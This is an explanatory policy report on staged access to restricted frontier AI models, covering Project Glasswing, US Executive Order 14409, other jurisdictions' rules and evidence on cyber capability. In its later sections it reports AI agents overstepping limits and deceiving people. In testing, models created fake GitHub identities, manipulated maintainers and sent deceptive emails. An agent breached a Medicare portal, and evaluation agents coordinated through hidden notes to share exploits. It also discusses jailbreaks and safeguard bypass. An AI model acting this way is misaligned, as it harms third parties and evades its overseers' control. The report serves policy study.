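# Deciding When to Expand, Limit or Delay Access to Restricted Frontier AI Models

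## What staged access is and why governments became involved

Staged access is the release of an AI model in steps, each of which admits more users or allows more uses than the one before. Developers use it for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones at the time. A restricted model is a frontier model that its developer or a government keeps from general use because of what it can do. Staged access goes back to 2019. It became urgent for governments in April 2026, when the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model to roughly fifty organisations instead of the public.

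### Using a model and holding a copy of it

A trained model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. A developer can keep the file on its own servers and let customers send requests over the internet (hosted access), or publish the file, which makes the model open-weight.

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, compares hosted access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Users can use a tool without getting the information needed to rebuild it. The developer can require a login, monitor use, block people who break the rules and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. None of this works once users have a copy, because the developer cannot take information back and recipients pass it on. Developers also cannot easily publish only the harmless part of a model. Shevlane gives the example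 of DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers released without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. The release could not produce text on its own, but users who found substitute code online had the full chatbot. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, argue that open-weight models could not meet legal rules that require developers to enforce safeguards or correct copies, because developers can do neither after the weights are out.

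By contrast, a developer can shut off hosted access, as Anthropic did for all users of two models in June 2026 after a White House directive. This prevents further use, but users keep what they have already obtained, such as a list of software flaws, a working attack, or a large set of answers for training a rival model (a practice called distillation).

### Why one skill serves attack and defence

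A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could exploit, and a patch is the correction that removes it. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw, such as an input that crashes a program or lets an outsider run commands on the machine. According to Epoch AI, a research group, an attacker must be able to both find the flaw and build the exploit. Security specialists call a flaw a zero-day while the software's makers do not know of it, and an N-day when it is public but many users have not installed the patch.

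Defenders need much the same abilities, because finding and proving a flaw takes the same work whether someone then reports it or uses it in an attack. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic staff searched for flaws. They put a program and its source code on a system isolated from the internet and gave the model a short instruction to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and produced a report and a proof-of-concept exploit. The exploit helps a maintainer confirm that the flaw is real and see what to fix, but a criminal could use it to attack systems that run the program.

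This makes it hard to train a model that can only defend. Anthropic did not set out to teach Mythos Preview to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching.

Developers rely on safeguards, which are measures that stop or limit dangerous use. The most common safeguard is a classifier, a separate AI system that reads requests and blocks or diverts the risky ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview sorts cyber requests into prohibited uses, such as writing computer worms; high-risk dual uses, such as exploit development; and ordinary dual uses, such as looking for vulnerabilities. This sorting is rough because a classifier has access to the request but not to the person's purpose.

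A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A universal jailbreak works across many requests. Before the public release of a later model, Claude Fable 5, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks preventing them completely is probably impossible. It says it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

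### The stages, and what each makes irreversible

Access to a frontier model can widen through six stages. Developers sometimes skip or combine stages, and access can stop widening at any of them.

The developer first uses the model internally. The main dangers at this stage are that the model damages the company's own systems or that someone steals the weights. Unless the weights are stolen, the company can still reverse everything. Anthropic gave staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the launch, after a 24-hour review of whether the model behaved as intended.

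The AI Security Institute, a British government body, provided an outside measurement of Mythos Preview by testing it on hacking exercises and a simulated attack on a corporate network. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that the model solved 73% of the expert-level exercises. A year earlier, no model could solve any of them. It also completed all 32 steps of the simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, on a network with no active defenders. Such tests produce little except knowledge, but publishing the results also shows rivals and attackers what is possible.

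The next group is trusted partners, which are organisations allowed to use a restricted model before general availability. They learn of flaws in software that other people run, and that knowledge can't be taken back. Each new partner also adds accounts that outsiders may try to get into. Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* reports that unauthorised users reached Mythos through private channels shortly after the limited release.

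At the stage of vetted professionals, people apply for access instead of the developer picking organisations. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026: one for defensive work, which individuals can join, one for firms and teams that test systems by attacking them with permission, and one for tests of critical systems such as power grids, where Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a similar scheme and gives an example of how the levels differ. The default GPT-5.5 refuses to write an exploit for a published flaw, while the version for verified defenders complies. The defenders' version refuses to run the exploit against a live target, and only the most permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, does it. Both companies can revoke the access of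 a member who breaks the rules, but this doesn't remove the exploits and attack tools that the member has already built.

At general availability, any customer can use a model under ordinary terms, with safeguards in place. Fable 5 reached this stage on 9 June 2026. When its classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, or about most of biology and chemistry, an older and weaker model answers instead. From this point attackers can look for jailbreaks too, and they may use one to cause harm before the developer fixes it. The developer can still withdraw the model without technical difficulty, but customers have begun to depend on it. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off three days after launch, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports frustration across the cyber and technology sectors.

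Releasing a model's weights openly is the last stage and the only one a developer cannot reverse. Users can remove the safeguards without the developer seeing it. Weights can also leak before the developer intends to release them. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and publish the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*).

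### From GPT-2 to structured access

The first well-known staged release was of GPT-2, a model whose weights OpenAI published. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, February 2019) announced the model, which was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI held back the full version for fear of malicious use and published a much smaller one. It then released larger versions one at a time, for a total of four sizes over nine months, and used the gaps to study misuse with outside research institutions. According to MIT Technology Review, the smallest version was about 8% of the full model's size and the next was roughly a quarter. Because published weights can't be recalled, OpenAI could control only the size of each model and when to release it.

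OpenAI found no malicious use of the versions of GPT-2 it had released, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a newsletter account of the company's interim report. That is weak evidence that staging prevents harm, because GPT-2 may simply not have been dangerous. The finding that others could replicate the model matters more for later cases. OpenAI knew of five groups that had replicated the full model, and in August 2019 two Brown University graduate students with no background in language modelling also did so. Some of the other groups also withheld their models, though none was required to. By the time OpenAI published the full version, other developers had already released larger models, and it kept to its schedule mainly to give the field a test case. One developer's delay limits access only until another developer releases an equally capable model.

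Academics then developed terms for the practice. Shevlane called controlled, arm's-length use "structured access" and divided its controls into two kinds. Use controls govern who may do what with the model, and modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding it to escape those limits. Use controls are nearly useless without the second kind, which is why he prefers hosting. Solaiman arranged releases along a gradient with six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a programming interface, downloadable and fully open. More openness makes outside audits and research easier but control harder, while keeping models closed concentrates power in a few rich companies. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) later added that release is only part of access, since a published model is of little use to someone who lacks the computers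 or the skill to run it.

Most of this work leaves decisions about access to the developer. Shevlane acknowledged that governments could regulate these decisions, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) goes further by proposing that regulators run the access tiers themselves.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and, unlike OpenAI with GPT-2 in 2019, could cite a specific danger. Its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When the experiment was repeated with Mythos Preview, it did so 181 times. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) name this ability as a primary reason for the limited release. The commentator thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI acted out of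 general precaution, whereas releasing Mythos Preview widely would have given attackers zero-day exploits for nearly all important software.

Anthropic shared the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. The twelve launch partners included Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. The terms limited use to cybersecurity work, chiefly finding and fixing flaws in the organisations' own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Classifiers monitored the partners' requests but did not block them, on the reasoning that trusted defenders needed the model's full capability.

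The purpose was to give defenders a head start, meaning time to use a capability before attackers have an equal one. Anthropic expected similar models to spread before long. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to release models of the same class once it had better safeguards. By late May the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and on 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

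### Why governments became involved

No rule required Anthropic to do any of this. Even its own safety policy did not require it to withhold the model, according to a footnote in the system card. Anthropic alone decided who could search the world's software with the best tool available. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying the company for access.

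Governments had reason to want a say because they are responsible for power grids, banks and public networks that run on the software in question. Jerome Powell, chair of the US Federal Reserve, warned the heads of the largest banks about the model, and the Governor of the Bank of England said it might "crack the whole cyber risk world open". US agencies also wanted to use it. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* describes talks between the White House and Anthropic while the company was in court with the Pentagon, which had declared it a supply chain risk. One official it quotes accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" but also said that the government had a responsibility to evaluate every model.

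Foreign policy was also a factor. Anthropic's terms already barred companies controlled from China and Russia, so Mosk observes that Glasswing worked much like an export control, though a private company had set the restrictions. Within weeks of the launch, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations, and in June it intervened directly with the directive on foreign users.

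### Expand, limit, delay

A government that takes part in these choices can make three decisions separately for each group of users.

- To expand access is to admit more users, allow more uses, or move the model to the next stage. The June enlargement of Glasswing was an expansion.
- To limit access is to hold the model to certain users or uses, or to cut back what it already allows. Fable 5's cyber classifiers are a limit. A suspension is the extreme case, in which nobody may use the model.
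- To delay access is to put off the next stage until a set date or until some condition holds, for example until partners have patched the worst flaws. Existing users carry on in the meantime.

A government can lift a limit or end a delay at any time, but it can reverse an expansion only while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Even then, it cannot recover what users have already obtained. Anthropic combined all three decisions in one release on 9 June 2026. It opened Fable 5 to everyone but blocked its use for hacking, and it delayed wider access to Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cyber safeguards, until it had a system for vetting applicants.

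## Which models the rules cover, and what the rules say today

The main US rule is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It concerns "covered frontier models", meaning models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The European Union's rules start from the computing power used in training. California's consider both computing power and the developer's revenue, while China's depend on whether the public can use the service. Each of these criteria leaves out some dangerous models and includes some harmless ones.

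### Executive Order 14409, provision by provision

Trump signed the order less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony for a similar one. According to O'Brien of the Associated Press, Trump had worried that the policy could weaken America's technological lead. The final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up secret tests, a government review and a clearinghouse for software flaws. Developers can decline to take part in any of these.

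Section 3(a) gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified process that tests what a model can do in cyber operations and sets the score at which it becomes "covered". Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Secrecy is somewhat useful because a developer that knew the tests could train a model to score just under the threshold. But a company also can't work out in advance whether its next model will be covered. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that companies wanted clarity early for this reason.

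The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, makes the determination. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the agency that protects civilian government networks. It is unclear whether "such a determination" means setting the threshold, designating a particular model, or both. The NSA knows more about hacking than any civilian agency. It also exploits software flaws to gather intelligence, so it has its own reasons to want early access to a model that finds them.

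Section 3(b) provides for a voluntary framework that lets developers do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get early access.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, and general availability can come much later, although O'Brien describes the review as lasting up to a month before public release. If a developer gave the government 30 days and its partners another 60, the public would get access 90 days after the government did. The order doesn't limit how long partners can have access before the public. It also lists no criteria for choosing partners, beyond the aims of secure innovation and better protection for critical infrastructure.

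The government must protect the models it receives against leaks, theft and misuse by insiders. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that gathering model details and threat data in federal systems would create a target for attackers. Developers who take part may also face probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and the results of earlier attempts to break it.

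Section 2 is about defence, and section 2(c) directs CISA to help government agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The text mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The order is therefore meant to widen access for some users while setting up a review that may delay access for others.

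Section 2(d) required the Treasury to form a cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, together with the NSA, CISA and other officials. Industry and infrastructure operators can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse is to coordinate the search for flaws so that organisations don't interfere with each other, check that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first, and help distribute the patches. The many flaws from Project Glasswing had already shown the need for this work. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

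Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that compulsory licensing would need either a new law from Congress or a basis in an existing statute, which the order does not invoke.

The system may not be voluntary in practice. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes what happened next in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners instead of launching it openly as planned. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. The Center says these events starkly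 contradict the order.

The criticism is fair as a description of the clause's effect, but the clause is narrower than the criticism implies. It limits how officials may read section 3 but does not stop them from using other laws, and section 5 expressly preserves agencies' existing powers. A developer deciding whether to submit a model therefore has to consider what else the government could do if the developer refuses.

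### The framework finished in August

A White House official said on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and staff from a wider group of companies, including Meta and Nvidia, went through the final version at the White House on 4 August. The public has had to rely on leaks from those meetings.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites several people briefed on the meetings, who said the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The order sets only one condition, a level of cyber capability. If the leaks are right, the framework has added two more, and a model could meet the cyber threshold in the NSA's test and still fall outside the review.

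During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, keep detailed logs of who uses it, and limit its own employees' access. Officials from several agencies would share the review work, and companies should submit models as close to release as possible. Submitting late makes the tests more realistic, since testers can learn little about the finished product from a half-trained version, but it also leaves little time to change anything if the tests go badly.

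The exemption for open models is the most consequential of the reported terms. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people who say the policy would not apply to open-source or open-weight models. Axios reports that the framework explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models after their release. There are practical reasons for the exemption. Open models did not yet match the best American ones, and the administration wanted to avoid rules so heavy that the US would lose the technology race to China. A voluntary American framework also could not bind Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI.

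The framework therefore reviews models that their developers could still switch off but leaves out open models, which nobody can recall once their weights are published. This omission would matter a great deal if an American company published the weights of a model as capable as Mythos Preview, though it matters little while open models lag well behind. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that some developers of open models are unsure whether they may submit a model at all, and that some fear customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved.

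The White House had not published the framework by early November. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes how the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for it in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, and sued four government bodies on 1 September. The first release ran to 132 pages, but officials had blacked out nearly everything of substance, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

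The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government then refused to release the key documents, despite an agreement it had made with the nonprofit in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index of withheld records that came with the government's letter of 30 October. The index lists 30 records totaling 60 pages. One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, and 28 are messages telling AI companies which partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model.

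The messages about partners listed in the index start on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework and one day before the limited release of GPT-5.6, so officials were evidently clearing partners before they had finished the rules. The index also shows that the government withheld the framework partly under an exemption for classified information. When Axios asked about the secrecy in August, a White House official said that not everything unclassified has to be broadcast. Either the framework's classification has changed since then or the official was speaking imprecisely.

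It is unclear whether foreign governments can be trusted partners. Conner (2026) adds in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders do not know whether the framework prevents American companies from sharing models with those governments.

A later agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", did not settle which models are covered. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with the White House in September. Duball describes it in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* as a four-point plan built on independent audits and stronger internal controls. Londono (2026) welcomes it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions open.

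### Rules elsewhere

Other governments draw the line in different places and have different powers once a model is over it.

| Rules | Models covered | Power over release |
|---|---|---|
| US, Executive Order 14409 | Models above a classified cyber threshold; reportedly closed-source only | Review for up to 30 days, if the developer agrees |
| EU, AI Act | General-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | The Commission can call on a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing |
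| UK | Models that developers agree to submit | Testing and advice |
| California, SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | None; the state can fine developers who break the disclosure rules |
| China, 2023 generative AI measures | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Security assessment and registration for services that could sway public opinion |

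The EU's rules give regulators the strongest formal powers in the West. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it based on factors such as its capabilities or number of users. Developers of models classed as posing systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

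These duties began on 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, so it could not yet have ordered a withdrawal when Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in April 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, called the digital omnibus, mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. The package did not change the compute threshold.

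The Act applies to models on the EU market, which leaves a gap for staged access. A model that a developer shares only with partners outside Europe is arguably not on that market, so European regulators may have no say during the months when a small group elsewhere is using it to search the world's software.

In the UK, the AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with developers. No statute requires companies to submit models or lets the institute block them. The tests have still produced some of the best public evidence on Mythos Preview. Besides hacking, the institute studies chemical and biological misuse and what models do without supervision. In the United States, before the order, Anthropic and OpenAI had similarly agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, access to major models before and after release. The Congressional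 Research Service notes that those agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for publishing results.

California's law took effect in January 2026. Larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and all developers above the compute threshold must publish a report when they release a new model. The law defines catastrophic risk much more broadly than the federal order does. Its definition includes help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control.

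China's 2023 measures were written largely to regulate content. They exempt developers who build or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they probably wouldn't cover a programme like Project Glasswing until the model's public release.

### Four ways of drawing the line

Regulators like **training compute** because a developer can estimate it before training even begins, and an outsider can check the estimate. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or piece of a word in the training text. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

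6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a third of the EU threshold. But DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on V3, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests when it appeared in January 2025. A compute threshold alone would not have covered it. The threshold would also have covered Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024 and is far behind the frontier in 2026. A model's training compute is fixed when training ends, while the frontier keeps moving and developers keep getting more from the same computing power.

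**Measured capability** is closer to what a government cares about, but the result depends on the test. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits, so a threshold based on that experiment would have left it out. But Anthropic had found it much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, and an attacker who can write exploits may need help only with finding flaws. A capability test can also cover too many models. With its safeguards off, Fable 5 would score the same as Mythos 5, though ordinary customers only get the version with safeguards. Whether the rules should cover Fable 5 therefore depends on whether someone finds a jailbreak. It makes more sense to test the underlying model when deciding whether to review it, and to test the safeguards when deciding who may use it.

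A threshold based on the **size of the developer** spares small companies paperwork, and California uses one for this purpose, combined with a compute threshold. But a developer's size is almost no guide to how dangerous its models are. Applied alone, a size threshold would cover DialoGPT, a weak chatbot discussed in the structured-access debate, because Microsoft made it, but would have missed the copy of GPT-2 that two graduate students made in 2019. It could also miss a more dangerous model. Nolan mentions Discovery Loop, a company that four senior Google researchers announced in August 2026, with Alphabet investing and supplying computing power for at least a year. A company like this could train a frontier model before it had much revenue.

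Size may also play an informal role in the US framework. Axios' sources expected it to leave out many companies with less advanced systems, and companies not invited to the August meeting did not learn what the framework contained.

**Marginal risk** is the risk that access to a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. In principle, it is the right measure to base access rules on, because holding back a model achieves little if attackers can download an equally capable one. But it is also the hardest measure to turn into a rule.

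How much a new model adds depends on the baseline. Suppose a second company builds a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. It adds nothing compared with all existing models, but it adds as much as Mythos Preview did in April compared with what criminals can actually get hold of. The baseline has to be the models attackers can use. Otherwise, the existence of the first restricted model would be an argument for releasing the second.

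The other reason is that small steps add up. If Anthropic had gone from Opus 4.6's two working Firefox exploits to Mythos Preview's 181 over ten releases, each adding about eighteen, a reviewer who compared each model only with the last might have approved all ten. Comparing each model with a fixed reference point, such as the models available on a certain date, would prevent this. A test based on marginal risk can also cover too many models. GPT-2 was a large step beyond the text generators available to the public in early 2019, yet OpenAI found no malicious use of the versions it released.

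The four measures work better in sequence than as alternatives. A government can use compute to learn early that a powerful model is coming, then use capability tests to decide whether the model is covered, and marginal risk to help decide how tightly to restrict it. The developer's size is useful mainly for deciding how much paperwork to require. The EU comes closest to this approach because it treats compute as a presumption that the developer or the Commission can overturn. Llama 3.1's developer could argue that its model should not be covered, and the Commission could designate a model below the threshold, such as DeepSeek-R1. But a developer below the threshold has no duty to notify the Commission, which would have to identify such a model itself.

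The American order covers models based on their capabilities, which avoids the errors of using compute as a proxy. But it relies on developers to take part voluntarily. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

### What a cyber-only threshold leaves out

The order's cyber threshold covers only some of the risks from misuse. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as the Center for American Progress summarises it, sorts frontier AI risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Misuse includes help with cyber, chemical, biological and radiological attacks. Malfunctions include loss of control over a model, and systemic risks include mass job losses.

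Biological misuse is the clearest omission. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models because it could not rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon. At about that time, no model could solve the AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking exercises. A threshold set to catch models like Mythos Preview would therefore have missed Claude Opus 4, however much it could help someone make such a weapon.

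This gap has mattered less so far than it might have, because the same general models have tended to improve at both cyber and biology. Fable 5, for example, has safeguards for both, and a government that reviews such a model for its cyber skills at least has access to it. The gap would be serious for a model built for biology, which might never come near the cyber threshold and which the order gives officials no way to designate.

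Agents that act on their own are a harder case because their actions may well be hacking. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A cyber benchmark can show that a model is able to break into a system when told to, but not whether it will do so unasked. Even a model of modest ability can do damage if it tries often enough.

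The AI Security Institute saw this happen in July 2026, while testing the hacking skills of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Nolan reports that the two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on the software site GitHub, tried to manipulate maintainers of real projects, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given the models internet access and turned off key safeguards, so the count doesn't measure how often customers would see such behaviour. The researchers still don't fully understand why the models moved from the test to real targets.

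In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The executive order would have done little about this, even if the framework had been ready. It provides for a review before a company releases a covered model to partners, but it does not require anyone to report what an agent does before or after that point. It also has no procedure for warning a foreign government whose systems an American model has entered. If the agent's model was below the cyber threshold, the review would not have applied.

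California's law requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. But its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A breach with minor effects in Australia would probably not qualify.

Timing is also a problem, because agents can cause harm while their developer is still testing them. OpenAI researchers traced a breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model got stuck on their security tasks. According to Nolan's summary of their conference talk, the agents began leaving each other notes in an internal software repository, then later used it to share partial exploits and divide up the work. The reported limits on employee access would restrict internal use during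 the 30-day review, but these agents were active while the model was still being evaluated. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan from the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation that would cover an earlier stage by having companies tell the government how they use AI to develop new models.

To cover these cases, a government would need separate tests for biological capability and for what agents do unprompted. It would also need a second trigger besides a planned release, such as a model's unauthorised intrusion into someone else's system. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach when it discovered it, regardless of the model's score on a hacking test.

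## Weighing cybersecurity

Once a government has decided that a model is covered, someone has to judge what wider access would do to the security of computer systems. This assessor has to estimate:

- how much the model helps attackers beyond the tools they already have;
- how much it helps defenders;
- how fast software makers and users fix the flaws that defenders find;
- how soon rival developers or open-weight models will match it.

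The estimates depend on each other. Finding ten thousand flaws with a model protects nobody until someone repairs them, and if attackers get an equally capable model a month later, most of the repairs will come too late. The 2026 evidence is strongest on attack skills because most tests measure those.

### How much a model helps attackers

Much of the public evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which uses two kinds of test. Capture-the-flag challenges each test a single skill by having the model break into a target system and retrieve hidden text. Cyber ranges are simulated networks where the model has to chain many steps together, as a real intruder would.

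AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model took over one cyber range completely in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete the range's 32 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure is poor evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

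The ranges were easier to attack than real networks because they had no defensive software, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the model started with access to the network. AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended business networks once inside, but AISI could not say whether well-defended networks would withstand it. The test may also have understated the model's ability. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker who used more tokens would probably have got further.

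In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. According to Epoch AI, Glasswing partners had been using this stronger version since 7 April. The British government's first published results therefore understated the capabilities of a model that about fifty organisations already had. A government review could do the same if a developer submits one version and releases another.

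AISI also tracks the length of the tasks a model can handle, measured by the time a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, but AISI can't say by how much, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

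In a June 2026 review, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model writes exploits, often for flaws that someone else has already found. Epoch AI therefore calls Mythos Preview a major advance in exploiting flaws and treats finding them as a separate question.

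All these tests measure what a model can do without safeguards, but most attackers would face them. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 simulated attack tasks at different levels of access. The safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt for ordinary customers, and blocked 46 for members of the tier for defensive work. They blocked none for teams with permission to test systems by attacking them, and the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards.

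An assessor needs the model's scores both with and without safeguards, because an attacker could bypass the safeguards through a jailbreak or a stolen account. Blocking the first prompt is a fairly weak test of those safeguards, since a determined attacker will rephrase the request and try again.

### How much it helps defenders

The evidence on defence is weaker. Only one of Epoch AI's benchmarks explicitly measures it, by asking models to write rules that detect intrusions. Epoch AI also found no benchmark for spotting flaws in source code that was still hard enough to tell the best models apart, so it counted the high- and critical-severity flaws that 21 notable organisations published. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May.

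That jump coincides with the launch of Mythos Preview, but also with a surge in spending, helped by Anthropic's usage credits and OpenAI's comparable programme, Daybreak. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, but the result suggests that the skill was less new than it seemed at the launch.

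Results varied widely between projects. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The model was much less useful to the maintainers of curl, one of the most heavily audited programs in the world. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that they received five findings: three false alarms, one bug with no security consequences and one real vulnerability. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools.

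Several AI tools had already searched curl, which probably explains part of the difference. Earlier searches explain less about Firefox, since Mozilla had already searched it with Opus 4.6, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

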